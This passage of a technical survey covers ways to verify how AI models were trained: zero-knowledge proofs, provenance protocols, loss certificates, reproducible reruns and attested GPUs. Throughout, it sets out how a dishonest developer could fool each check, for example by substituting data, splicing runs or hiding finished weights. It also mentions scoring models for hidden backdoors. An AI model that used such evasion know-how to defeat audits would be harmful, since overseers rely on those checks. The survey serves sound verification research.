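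Developers often filter with a neural network that classifies each document by quality or topic. A classifier with 100 million parameters uses about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, or 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the corpus. The fastest provers of forward passes need about 0.3 picoseconds per FLOP on an H100, so the proof would take about 250,000 H100-hours. At zkLLM's 15 picoseconds per FLOP, it would take 12.5 million A100-hours.

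The table uses the faster speed for the classifiers and a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Work on 15 trillion tokens | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a proof-friendly hash | 20,000 | $40,000 | 0.07% |
| Proving a 100-million-parameter classifier | 250,000 | $500,000 | 0.9% |
| Proving SHA-256 | 2 million | $4 million | 7% |
| Proving a 1-billion-parameter classifier | 2.5 million | $5 million | 9% |
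| Proving an 8-billion-parameter classifier | 20 million | $40 million | 74% |

These figures are probably too low for the smaller classifiers, because the 0.3 picoseconds come from much larger models, which use a GPU more fully. They also cover only the documents that remain after filtering. If the filter keeps one token in ten and the proof has to include the rejected documents, every figure rises about tenfold, and proving the largest classifier takes seven times as long as training the model.

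Proving a classifier is easier than proving training in one respect, because the proof doesn't have to reproduce floating-point rounding if the developer and the regulator agree that a fixed-point version of the classifier is the official filter. By Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures for exact floating-point proofs, proving one run of the 100-million-parameter classifier on a 1,000-token document would take about 2,500 GPU-hours. A fixed-point proof at 0.3 picoseconds per FLOP takes 0.06 seconds.

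Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the classifier's results only for a random sample of documents. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the flagged share of the corpus exceeds the flagged share of n sampled documents by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). For a margin of one percentage point and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the developer needs to sample about 69,000 documents, however large the corpus is. With the fixed-point classifier, proving the results for that many documents takes a little over an hour on one H100. A margin of 0.1 percentage points requires 100 times as many documents.

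Sampling works well for checking claims about percentages but poorly for detecting rare, dangerous material. If one document in 100,000 is about engineering pathogens, those documents total 150 million tokens, yet a sample of 69,000 documents has a 50% chance of including none of them. Also, the classifier is public in this scheme, so a dishonest developer could reword flagged documents until they pass.

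### ZKPROV: a signature without a link to training

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) reports proofs that take about a second and are supposed to show that a language model was trained on an approved dataset. In its example, a hospital signs a commitment to a dataset together with a description of it. A company fine-tunes a model on the data and computes how much each layer's weights changed. For each layer, it then multiplies the changes by a random-looking vector to get a single number that serves as their fingerprint.

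When a user asks the model a question, the company returns the answer with a proof that the hospital's signature is valid, the fingerprints are correct, and the weight changes equal the difference between the new model's weights and the original's.

None of these checks involves the contents of the dataset. A company could fine-tune on stolen records, subtract the old weights from the new ones and compute the fingerprints in the same way. Every check would pass if the company also had the hospital's signature for the approved dataset. The vectors come from random values the company used to commit to that signature, but this doesn't make the weights depend on the hospital's data.

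Namazi and colleagues list protection against this kind of substitution among ZKPROV's security properties. But their security proof counts an attack as successful only if the company uses a description the hospital never signed, so it doesn't cover a company that has a real signature and trains on other data. ZKPROV also ties the proof to the question and answer by hashing them together, but it doesn't prove that the answer came from the model.

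The reported times are hard to interpret. The test model was Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions, and the prover ran on a MacBook Air. For 8 layers, proving took 0.84 seconds and checking took 0.43 seconds. For 32 layers, they took 1.45 and 1.06 seconds. With 8 layers, the paper gives the same times for one dataset as for three, and elsewhere it gives 122 seconds for a proof without explaining the difference. It also counts only about 10,000 constraints for a dataset with 800,000 parameters, although the fingerprints need a multiplication for every parameter. The timed proof may therefore have covered only a small part of the weights.

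Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with Kaizen to prove that the training itself was correct. That would close the gap, provided both proofs used the same commitments, but it would bring back the computational overhead that ZKPROV avoids.

### The TU Delft protocol: gradient steps and membership

In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Sharma (2026) combines a proof of gradient descent with proofs of where the training data came from. Sharma gives the example of a bank that suspects a company of training a credit-scoring model on stolen customer records. The bank could make its case by giving an auditor the records, but that might break data protection law.

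In Sharma's protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to its records before training. The company commits to each column of its training data, such as all the credit limits or all the ages, because the sumcheck proofs of training work on columns. It also commits to each customer's record separately. The same record always gives the same commitment, so the bank can check the company's list of commitments against its own records. For each commitment, the bank then gives the auditor a proof that the record is or isn't in the bank's dataset.

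Sharma tested this with linear and logistic regression on credit-card data, with up to 23 features per customer. For 256 customers, proving one gradient step took about 3 seconds on a single thread. The proof was about 80 KB and took half a second to check. Each membership proof added 20 KB and about 4.5 milliseconds.

The 256 customers are the whole training dataset, although the thesis's abstract describes 256 as a batch size. The prover has to go through the whole dataset at every step, however small the batch is. For all 30,000 customers in the original data, Sharma estimates 6 minutes per step, or about 10 hours for 100 steps. In pretraining, the same method would go through trillions of tokens at each of about a million steps.

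The membership proofs take little time, but they add up to a lot of data. They would total 600 MB for 30,000 records. For a corpus of 15 billion documents with 1,000 tokens each, they would total 300 TB, five times the size of the corpus. A recursive proof could merge the proofs.

The protocol also has a serious loophole, which Sharma acknowledges. It does not check that the company's two commitments contain the same data. A company could commit to stolen records by column, train on them, and commit to clean records one by one, and the auditor would accept both proofs. Sharma proposes opening both commitments at the same random point to show that they match, but has not implemented this.

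Even then, the company could alter each stolen record slightly, for example by adding a dollar to a bill, and the bank's proof would correctly show that the altered record isn't in its dataset. In Sharma's simulated audits of 4,096 training records, the auditor identified every record that came from the bank, but none of the simulated companies tried to cheat.

### The missing link to the weights

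A proof of the data pipeline ends with a commitment to a training corpus, but it does not show that the model's weights came from that corpus alone. A developer could prove that a clean corpus passed every filter and then train on a different one, add a few million documents to it, or start from weights copied from another company.

The commitment still has some value without that link, because the developer can't later change its account of the data. If a whistleblower or a court case reveals the real training data, anyone who has it can compare it with the commitment.

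A verifier could also look for traces of the corpus in the finished model. Membership inference attacks do this by estimating from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular record. Sharma cites a proof that bounding the false alarm rate requires a comparison model trained without that record, which a verifier rarely has. Data owners can also plant marked examples and later test whether a model reproduces them, but they must plant them before anyone copies the data. Both methods can suggest that a model was trained on certain data, but neither can show that it was trained on nothing else.

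The most direct remedy is to tie the batches used in training to the committed corpus. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the developer commits to the inputs of every step during training. The verifier later picks random steps and random positions in their batches. The committed seed determines which document belongs at each position, and the developer proves with a Merkle path that the input came from that document. With a proof-friendly hash, proving a path takes about 1,500 constraints, or 1.5 milliseconds on one GPU.

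If the developer trained on α times as much data as it committed to, only 1/α of the inputs can match the corpus. The chance that Q random checks all miss the extra data is α^(−Q). To catch the developer with 99% probability, the verifier needs 2 checks if the real dataset was ten times as large as the committed one, 7 if twice as large, and 49 if 10% larger.

Small additions are much harder to catch. If the developer added 150 million tokens to the 15 trillion, the verifier would need about 460,000 checks. Yet 150 million tokens could be enough to teach a model the answers to many benchmarks.

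The checks also show only that the committed inputs came from the corpus. A dishonest developer could commit to clean inputs and compute the weight update from different ones. To rule this out, the developer also has to prove the computation in the sampled steps.

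## Proving a property of the finished model

A developer can prove a property of the finished weights without proving the training steps. The proof then takes the same amount of computation whether training took ten steps or a million, but the verifier learns nothing about how the developer arrived at the weights.

### Closeness to the optimum

In logistic regression, the training data determine the best possible weights, so a verifier can check whether the developer's weights are close to them. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, by Tan, Gascón and colleagues, presents a way to prove that they are.

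Nobody can compute the best weights exactly, so the proof uses the gradient of the loss instead. The loss measures the model's error on the training data, and its gradient is zero at the optimum. Developers usually add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages extreme values. The penalty's gradient changes by λ for every unit the weights move. If the rest of the loss is convex, meaning it curves upwards or stays straight in every direction, it can add to this change but never cancel it. A model w that is far from the optimum w* therefore has a large gradient, which gives the condition the developer proves:

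‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

For example, take a model with one weight and the loss ½(w − 4)² + ½w², so that λ is 1. The gradient is 2w − 4. At w = 2.1 it is 0.2, so the weight is at most 0.2 away from the optimum. The optimum is 2, so the true distance is 0.1. The verifier doesn't need to know the true distance, because the bound never understates it.

The developer has to prove only one gradient, computed over the whole committed dataset. Rounding could make that gradient look too small, so the prover stores every number as a range. The product 1.11 × 2.22 becomes "between 2.46 and 2.47", and later operations compute both ends of the range. The prover also replaces the smooth curve that turns a total into a probability with two sets of straight lines, one never above the curve and one never below it. These approximations can make the proved distance too large but never too small. They accounted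 for nearly all of the proved distance in the tests on logistic regression, mainly because of the straight lines.

Closeness to the optimal model limits how much predictions can differ. For a record x, the two models' predicted probabilities differ by at most 0.25 × ‖x‖ × ε, where ε is the proved distance. With ε at 0.01, this bound was less than 0.05 for most records in the test data. If the optimal model gives such a record a probability of 0.56, every model within that distance gives it a probability above 0.5 and predicts the same class.

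### Five datasets and a break-even point

Tan and colleagues tested logistic regression on five datasets, using 16 threads on a cloud server with 32 GB of memory.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Proving time | Data sent | Proved distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (Adult) | 30,162 | 44 | 0.22 h | 4 GB | 0.0073 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 51 | 0.38 h | 12 GB | 0.0084 |
| Heart disease | 246,013 | 121 | 4.9 h | 106 GB | 0.0081 |
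| Chess, smaller sample | 524,287 | 19 | 1.7 h | 139 GB | 0.0077 |
| Chess, larger sample | 1,048,575 | 19 | 3.4 h | 203 GB | 0.0080 |

They also tested support vector machines, another simple type of classifier. Proving times were almost the same, but the proved distance reached 0.061 on the heart-disease data.

All the models trained for 1,000 passes over the data. Tan and colleagues estimate that Garg and colleagues' step-by-step proof of that many passes would take 145 hours on a dataset about the size of the heart-disease one, 30 times as long as their own. The advantage depends on the number of passes, because Garg and colleagues' prover takes about an hour for the data checks plus 518 seconds per pass. It would finish sooner for any run of fewer than about 27 passes. Garg and colleagues' prover also used a single thread, and the gap at 1,000 passes is less than twofold in processor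 time.

Comparing circuit sizes gives a similar result. Proving all 1,000 passes takes about 246 times as many Boolean gates as proving closeness to the optimum, but only about four times as many finite-field multiplications. With a proof system that works on field elements, proving closeness to the optimum would therefore save work only on runs longer than about 220 to 270 passes.

### Choosing a convenient random seed

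This design was meant both to save time and to address a weakness of step-by-step proofs. A developer could try many random seeds and keep a model that happens to reject a particular loan applicant, and a step-by-step proof for that model would still be valid. Confidential-DPproof prevents this by letting the auditor help choose the seed, but a developer with many verifiers would have to retrain the model for each one.

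Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 models with different seeds on each dataset. Between 1.5% and 13.5% of the confident predictions changed class in at least one model. A cheater could flip any one of these predictions, but not all of them at once. Among 1,000 randomly drawn models within 0.01 of the optimum, no confident predictions changed, but 10% to 16% of the borderline ones did.

The seed effect is surprisingly large, because seeds should hardly matter once training reaches the optimum. In a separate experiment on the census data, all 1,000 trained models had a bound below 0.00001, which is too small for a confident prediction to flip. The models in the seed experiment presumably stopped much further from the optimum. If so, a step-by-step proof of a longer run would also remove most of the problem.

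Because of this tolerance, the proof may also miss a small amount of undeclared data. Extra records move the weights away from the optimum for the committed dataset, but a few among tens of thousands might move them too little for the proof to detect. The proof doesn't show which algorithm the developer ran or how much compute the developer used.

### Why this fails for deep networks

A deep network has no single optimum. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, gives a network that behaves identically but has different weights. Training can also end at many points where the gradient is zero, some much better than others. A small gradient therefore doesn't show how close a model is to the best one. Tan and colleagues cite research that recasts some small networks as convex problems, but they tested none of these and acknowledge that their method can't replace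 Kaizen.

Large language models raise two further difficulties. Developers usually stop pretraining when they have used up the planned compute, whether or not the gradient has reached zero. The proof also requires a gradient over the whole dataset, which takes a forward and backward pass on every token. That is little computation compared with training for 1,000 passes over a small table, but a frontier model sees most of its training data only about once, so this one gradient would take about as much arithmetic as the entire run.

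In June 2026, four of the same researchers proposed a different property for deep networks. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* relies on the observation that models tend to handle new data better when small changes to their weights barely affect the loss. The developer takes a few small batches of training data, slightly changes the weights after each one, and records how sensitive the loss is each time. Erratic readings suggest that the model has overfitted or hides a backdoor. In pairs of image models with equal accuracy on the test an auditor would see, the faulty model's score was 3 to 16 times as high as the sound one's.

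For the VGG-11 image network, proving five such nudges on eight images each would take an estimated 89 minutes, while proving 150 passes of training would take 118,671 hours. Both figures are extrapolated from Kaizen's timings. For Llama 3.1 405B, the same test on eight texts per nudge would take about 340 A100-hours by the earlier extrapolation from VeriLoRA, or 13,000 if VeriLoRA's timings cover only one layer. Either figure is less than 0.02% of the 85 million A100-hours of training. But the score measures quality, so a good model trained with more compute than the developer declared would pass. The verifier also has to calibrate the score on similar models whose quality is already known.

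### Committing first, testing afterwards

For language models, a simpler property is how well the model predicts text. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that proves a hidden model's loss on texts chosen by an auditor. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of about 1.39.

1. The auditor specifies the measure, such as the average loss, and the range of values it will accept.
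2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them and commits to the result and to the output of each layer.
5. The developer proves the computation from the last layer back to the first. At each layer, sumcheck turns a claim about the output into one claim about the input and another about the weights. The auditor checks that the claim about each layer's input matches the claim about the output of the layer below.
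6. The developer opens the commitments at the few points that remain. The auditor accepts if every check passes and the result is in the agreed range.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters most, because a developer who saw the texts before committing could train on them and get an excellent score. For the same reason, the auditor needs texts that the developer can't have seen, which rules out public benchmarks. Each set can be used for only one test, since the developer can train its next model on it.

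The auditor can replace the loss with another measure, such as the difference in loss between texts about two groups of people, or how readily the model refuses harmful requests. To check a claim about fine-tuning, the auditor can compare the model with an earlier version. In earlier work cited by Liang and colleagues, further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, which raised the typical probability of the right word from 27% to 37%.

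### What the timings cover

The table gives the times for one 512-token sequence on a 40-gigabyte A100. The developer has to commit to the weights only once.

| Model | Parameters | Committing to weights | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.1 billion | 138 s | 53 s | 0.42 s |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 175 s | 59 s | 0.43 s |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 171 s | 41 s | 0.41 s |
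| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 206 s | 42 s | 0.42 s |
| Largest model tested | 13 billion | about 1,700 s | 131 s | under 0.5 s |

Liang and colleagues did not time complete proofs. They timed the main operations separately, on synthetic numbers with the same dimensions as the real models, and added up the results. None of their experiments proved the loss of a real model on real text. They estimated some of the figures for the non-linear functions from measurements at other sizes. The paper is unclear about whether the proving times include the commitments to each layer's output, which the developer has to make anew for every audit.

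This approach takes little computation because it proves less, not because its prover is much faster. Xia and colleagues calculate a proving time of 0.26 seconds per token for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.39 for zkLLM, whose GPU code the new prover partly reuses. The new prover still takes roughly 1,500 times as long as a plain forward pass.

Softmax takes 56% to 64% of the proving time for the four smaller models. That time depends more on the number of attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens with one another, than on the number of parameters. This helps explain why Qwen2.5, with 12 heads per layer, takes less time to prove than the slightly smaller OPT, which has 32.

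### Ten thousand sequences on a frontier model

Llama 3.1 405B has 31 times as many parameters as the largest model in the table. If proving time grows in proportion, proving one sequence takes 68 minutes, and proving 10,000 sequences takes about 11,000 A100-hours. Training the model would take 85 million A100-hours, so the certificate would add about 0.013% to the training compute.

The true figure could be lower, because in the tests, proving a model with 104 times as many parameters took only 8.3 times as long. If proving time instead scales with the number of intermediate values, which is about ten times as high for Llama as for a 13-billion-parameter model, the total is about 3,600 A100-hours. At the speed of the fastest provers of 2026, it would be about 350 H100-hours. Committing to the weights adds 14 to 16 hours on one A100.

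Many audits would also need far fewer sequences. If the loss typically varies by 0.5 from one sequence to the next, the average over 100 sequences is accurate to about 0.05. That is enough to detect an improvement like the one on biomedical text, at a hundredth of the cost, though detecting rare failures would require many more sequences.

An auditor with access to the weights could compute the loss on all 10,000 sequences in about 3 H100-hours. The proof needs more compute than that only because it keeps the weights secret.

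The certificate applies to a version of the committed weights rounded to integers for the proof. It doesn't show that the company serves that model to customers. Showing that would require proofs of individual answers.

### What a low loss says about the training data

Liang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could also test for a single text, because a model that has memorised a text predicts it unusually well. But a low loss may only mean that the text is a standard licence agreement or a famous speech, or that the model learned it from quotations elsewhere.

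The signal can also be very weak. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* tests an image model on 1,000 of its training images and 1,000 others. If one image were drawn at random from each group, comparing their losses would identify the training image 49% of the time, no better than chance. Comparing their sharpness scores would identify it 56% of the time. Language models may behave differently, but an auditor can't conclude from an ordinary-looking loss that a text was absent from the corpus.

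Random strings give much stronger evidence. Suppose a publisher hides a random 20-digit number in its articles. A model that has never seen the number gives the right digits a probability of 10⁻²⁰ on average. The chance that such a model gives them a probability of one in a million or more is at most 1 in 10¹⁴. A proof that the model has a low loss on the number would therefore be almost conclusive evidence that the publisher's text, or a copy of it, was in the training data. A high loss would not prove that the text was absent, since the developer could have removed the number or trained the model to forget it.

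Whichever test is used, the developer proves nothing about a training dataset, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of where a model came from. A company could download another developer's open model, commit to its weights and obtain a valid certificate without training anything.

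## Recomputation and trusted hardware instead of a proof

An auditor who trains the model again and gets the same weights has checked every step, using about as much compute as the original run. At the lowest overhead reported for a large model, a full proof would take about 80 times as much compute as the original run. But the auditor needs the data, the code and the starting weights to repeat the training. Two honest runs must also give identical results, which GPUs don't guarantee by default.

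Developers could instead train on chips that sign a record of the software they ran. That keeps the data and weights secret, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Spot checks on a training record

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) described an early scheme for checking training by repeating it. The developer puts the details of the run into a Merkle tree and signs the root, and a verifier can repeat all or part of the run. The scheme assumes that the same inputs always produce the same weights.

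Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, allows for small differences when training is repeated. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes it, the developer hands over a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and lists the data that led to each one. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and rejects the record if the result is too far from the developer's.

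This tolerance makes forgery possible, and Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers that show how to fool the check. Baker and colleagues describe another attack, in which a developer joins pieces of different runs and presents them as one. Only the joins are false, so a verifier who recomputes a few random segments will probably miss them.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed two defences. The developer commits in advance to a random seed, which prevents it from choosing starting weights or a data order that would steer training towards a particular result. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint predicts the most recent training examples unusually well, because models tend to overfit briefly to data they have just seen. In experiments, these checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

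Both defences have limits. Srivastava and colleagues note that models may not always overfit in this way. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer can't fix the data order in advance if the model generates its own training data, as in some reinforcement learning.

They also describe an attack in which a developer submits a "training" program that reads finished weights hidden in the data and copies them into the model. Anyone who reran this program would get exactly the declared weights, so the verifier also has to inspect the code.

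### Why two honest runs give different weights

Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, and a GPU doesn't always add in the same order. *DASH* (2026) identifies the backward pass of attention as one important case. The gradient for each query token is a sum of contributions from many other tokens. The GPU divides those tokens among its processors, and each processor adds its part to a shared total when it finishes. The finishing order varies from run to run, so the rounding does too. The usual remedy is to make the processors add their parts in a fixed order, but then some of them have to wait.

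GPU models differ in their number of processors and amount of memory, so they divide up matrix products differently. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but the same settings gave different weights on another type. The random numbers can also differ. One PyTorch function gave the same output on five GPU types only when generating 40,960 numbers or fewer, so the team generated longer lists in pieces.

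### Copying the trainer's rounding

Srivastava and colleagues' method makes runs on different GPUs agree exactly. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit precision and rounds the results to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs start in the last few digits, so rounding removes nearly all of them.

Rounding fails when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to one decimal place. The trainer's GPU gets 2.4499 and the auditor's gets 2.4501, which round to 2.4 and 2.5. The trainer therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor uses the log to round down to 2.4 as well.

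The trainer logs a rounding direction only when the result is far enough from its rounded value, and otherwise logs "ignore", because copying every direction would cause new errors. For example, if the trainer rounds 2.3999 up to 2.4, an auditor who gets 2.4001 and also rounds up ends at 2.5. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit in one byte.

With this log, the auditor reproduced the trainer's weights exactly for every pairing of three Nvidia GPU types: the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti. The table gives the figures per training step.

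| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 million | 117 million |
| Task | Training on CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning on Shakespeare |
| Batch | 64 images | 8 texts of 64 tokens |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log | 91–96 MB | 18–20 MB |
| Roundings the auditor had to correct | about 25 | about 21 |

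The added time looks small partly because the 8-second baseline is slow. A GPT-2 step on 512 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which any of these cards should finish in well under a second at 32 bits. The baseline may include 64-bit arithmetic, which these cards run at most at about a thirtieth of their 32-bit speed. The slowdown compared with ordinary training is therefore probably much larger than the table suggests.

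Srivastava and colleagues regard storage as their main limitation. Training ResNet-50 for 100 passes over the data takes about 78,000 steps, so the log for this small model would fill about 7 TB. They say that saving GPT-2's weights at every step, as a strict form of proof-of-learning would require, takes more than 140 times as much space as their log. That comparison assumes the weights take up 2.78 GB, but GPT-2's 117 million weights take up only 0.47 GB at 32 bits. ResNet-50's weights take up about 92 MB, no more than its log for each step.

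The log would be unmanageably large for a frontier model. Judging by the number and width of its layers, Llama 3.1 405B has about 220 times as many values per token as GPT-2. At the same rate of logging, its training run would produce more than 100 exabytes (100 million terabytes) of logs. The auditor of ResNet-50 needed only about 25 of the 456 million entries in each step, so nearly all of this data would go unused, but nobody knows in advance which entries an audit will need.

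### Narrowing a dispute to a few steps

If the auditor's weights differ from the trainer's, a third party needs to know who is wrong. Srivastava and colleagues have both parties hash their weights at regular intervals, every five steps in the timed tests, and build a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the roots match, the audit is over. If not, the parties compare the two hashes below the root, move to the first one that differs, and continue down the tree. For the 78,000 steps of ResNet-50, they need about 14 rounds to find the first checkpoint at which their weights differ.

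A judge then has to repeat only the five steps between them. This also protects an honest trainer from a false accusation, because the auditor has to show where the run went wrong. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

A dishonest trainer could falsify the log to influence the auditor's rounding. About 25 values per step fall close to a rounding boundary, which would give the trainer some two million chances to do this over the ResNet-50 run. But each change affects only a value's last digit, and the trainer must still use the agreed data and settings. In the tests, training on different GPU types produced weights about 1.1 apart by a standard distance measure, while different data orders produced weights 133 apart. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that such tampering poses little risk to a client who would accept any data order, but they leave a full analysis to future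 work.

### One honest provider is enough

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar procedure for clients who rent computing power. It builds on refereed delegation, an older technique in which a client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their answers differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. The client gets the correct result as long as one provider is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the client may accept a wrong model, and no dispute starts if they all return the same one.

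Verde's referee first looks for the step where two providers diverged. Each provider saves, for example, 100 evenly spaced checkpoints during training and sends their hashes to the referee. The referee finds the first mismatch, and the providers rerun the hundredth of the run that ends there, saving 100 new checkpoints for the next round. For a run of a million steps, three rounds are enough to find the step, and each provider repeats only about 1% of its work.

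The referee then looks for the first operation within that step where the providers disagree, such as a single matrix product. Each provider has hashed the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the root of these hashes is the checkpoint hash from the first stage, so a provider can't change the values it reported between the two stages. If the providers agree on an operation's inputs but not on its output, the referee recomputes that one operation. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

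Hashing adds little work. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimiser state of an 8-billion-parameter model on one computer. At that speed, one computer would take almost 13 minutes to hash those of Llama 3.1 405B, but Meta trained the model on about 2,000 servers. If they shared the work, each would need less than half a second, compared with about six seconds for a training step.

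Verde's providers use a software library, RepOps, instead of logging roundings. RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. For a matrix product, the GPU can compute many entries at once, but it must add the terms of each entry one after another. RepOps increased training time for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 67% on an A100 and by 374% on an older T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA took 126% longer.

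RepOps needs no log, but it works only with 32-bit numbers and a single GPU. An A100 multiplies 16-bit matrices 16 times as fast as it performs ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so a developer who normally trains at 16 bits could lose far more than 67%.

### Reproducibility on identical GPUs

The two parties can get matching results much more easily when they use the same type of GPU and the same software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much determinism slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s.

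| Sequence length | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 532 ms | 540 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999 ms | 1,038 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,130 ms | 1,222 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention, which takes up a larger share of each training step as sequences get longer. Fixing the order of addition in the other matrix products added only about 0.8%.

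These tests didn't include tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several GPUs that must then add up their partial results. For large transfers, the better of two deterministic settings cut the speed of this exchange by 64%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this could add 6–10% to the step time, but say the effect may be small if the GPUs can compute while they exchange data. They haven't measured it in a complete training run.

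Some developers already train deterministically for their own reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic software that covers DeepSeek's whole training process and helps its engineers find bugs and hardware faults. The lab reports "minimal performance overhead" but gives no overall figure.

Newer attention software has nearly eliminated the slowdown from deterministic training on small models. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that the deterministic modes of two widely used attention programs, FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, take 24% and 19% longer than their ordinary modes. With FoldAttention's method, a full training step of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took within 0.5% of the ordinary time. Three runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights.

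Reinforcement learning also requires reproducible text generation, because the model trains on its own answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation in generated text to changes in the number of requests a server handles at once, which alter how the GPU divides its sums. The lab's first fix, in September 2025, reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The lab later helped extend the approach to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

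### The cost of a repeat, and who sees the model

At 40% of the chips' peak speed, training Llama 3.1 405B would take an estimated 27 million H100-hours and cost about $53 million. Repeating the whole run to check it would bring the total to about $115 million if making both runs deterministic slowed each by 8%. The auditor would need 16,384 H100s to finish as quickly as Meta did.

Repeating a random 1% of the steps would cost about $500,000, far less than the roughly $4 million it would cost to make the original run deterministic. If a developer had faked 1,000 of the million steps, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 23,000. But the check would miss a single false join between two runs 99% of the time.

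In practice, the auditor can't easily start at any step, because recomputing a step requires the weights and optimiser state from just before it. These take up about 4.9 TB for a model of this size, so saving them at every step would require almost 5 million TB. Saving them every 1,000 steps needs a thousandth of that, but the auditor then has to repeat whole stretches of 1,000 steps. Ten such stretches also make up 1% of the run, but an auditor who checked them would miss 1,000 consecutive faked steps about 98% of the time.

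The table compares the options for a run of this size. The figures for repeats assume an 8% slowdown from determinism, except the Verde figure, which assumes RepOps' 67% slowdown.

| Method | Extra compute, in training runs | Who else sees the data and weights | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof at the lowest overhead | about 80 | Nobody | Cryptography |
| Complete repeat | about 1.2 | The auditor | An honest auditor |
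| Verde with two providers | about 2.3 | Both providers | One honest provider |
| Repeat of 1% of the run | about 0.1 | The auditor, for the sampled parts | An honest auditor and a lucky enough sample |
| Attested GPUs | 0.1–0.25 on one server | Nobody | The chip manufacturer |

Repeating only part of a training run doesn't keep the model much more secret than repeating all of it. Each checkpoint contains all the weights, so an auditor who repeats even one step near the end of the run sees an almost finished model. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that two competing training services could audit each other. This may suit a client with a small model, but a frontier developer would be very unlikely to give its weights to a competitor.

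For agreements between rival states, Baker and colleagues propose that the auditor repeat parts of the run on a small cluster that both sides have inspected and physically secured. The auditor would get the result of the comparison but couldn't take the weights away. Alternatively, the developer could repeat the chosen step itself and prove the result in zero knowledge.

### Chips that sign a record of the run

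Recent Nvidia GPUs have a confidential-computing mode, which hides data and weights from whoever operates the servers. The processor and GPUs encrypt everything they exchange. In a step called attestation, the hardware also measures the software at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier can check the signature and compare the measurement with that of an agreed training program. If the program also hashes its data and final weights, the verifier can link the model to the data without seeing either.

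Attestation doesn't require repeating the training run, but encryption slows training. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared runs with and without confidential computing on one server with eight B200 GPUs. In 16-bit training, confidential computing made each step 13% longer for a model with 41 billion parameters and 11% longer for a model with about 43 billion parameters that uses only some of them for each token. In 8-bit training, it made each step 24% longer for the first model. The GPUs computed equally fast in both cases, and all the extra time went into encrypting the data they sent each other. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai. They didn't test whether the protection withstands attacks.

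*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a far larger slowdown. On four GPUs, each training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. The GPUs were exchanging many small messages and had to encrypt and authenticate each one. Combining them into larger messages reduced the slowdown for that model to about threefold. The two studies used different models and divided the work differently, so their results don't give a single figure for the slowdown from confidential training.

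Neither figure covers a frontier run, which needs thousands of servers. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential computing prevents GPUs in different servers from sending data directly to each other's network cards. The data has to take a slower route through the main processors, over an encrypted link that carries about 10 GB per second per GPU. They didn't measure how much this slows training.

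The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer to guard its keys and to build chips without hidden flaws. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU could destroy the guarantee for all clients. Baker and colleagues say a chip vendor might collude with a developer, especially if both are in the same country. A rival state would therefore have little reason to accept a signature from an American chip as evidence about an American developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that designing, certifying and installing chips made specifically for verification would take six to ten years.

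## Proving randomly sampled steps

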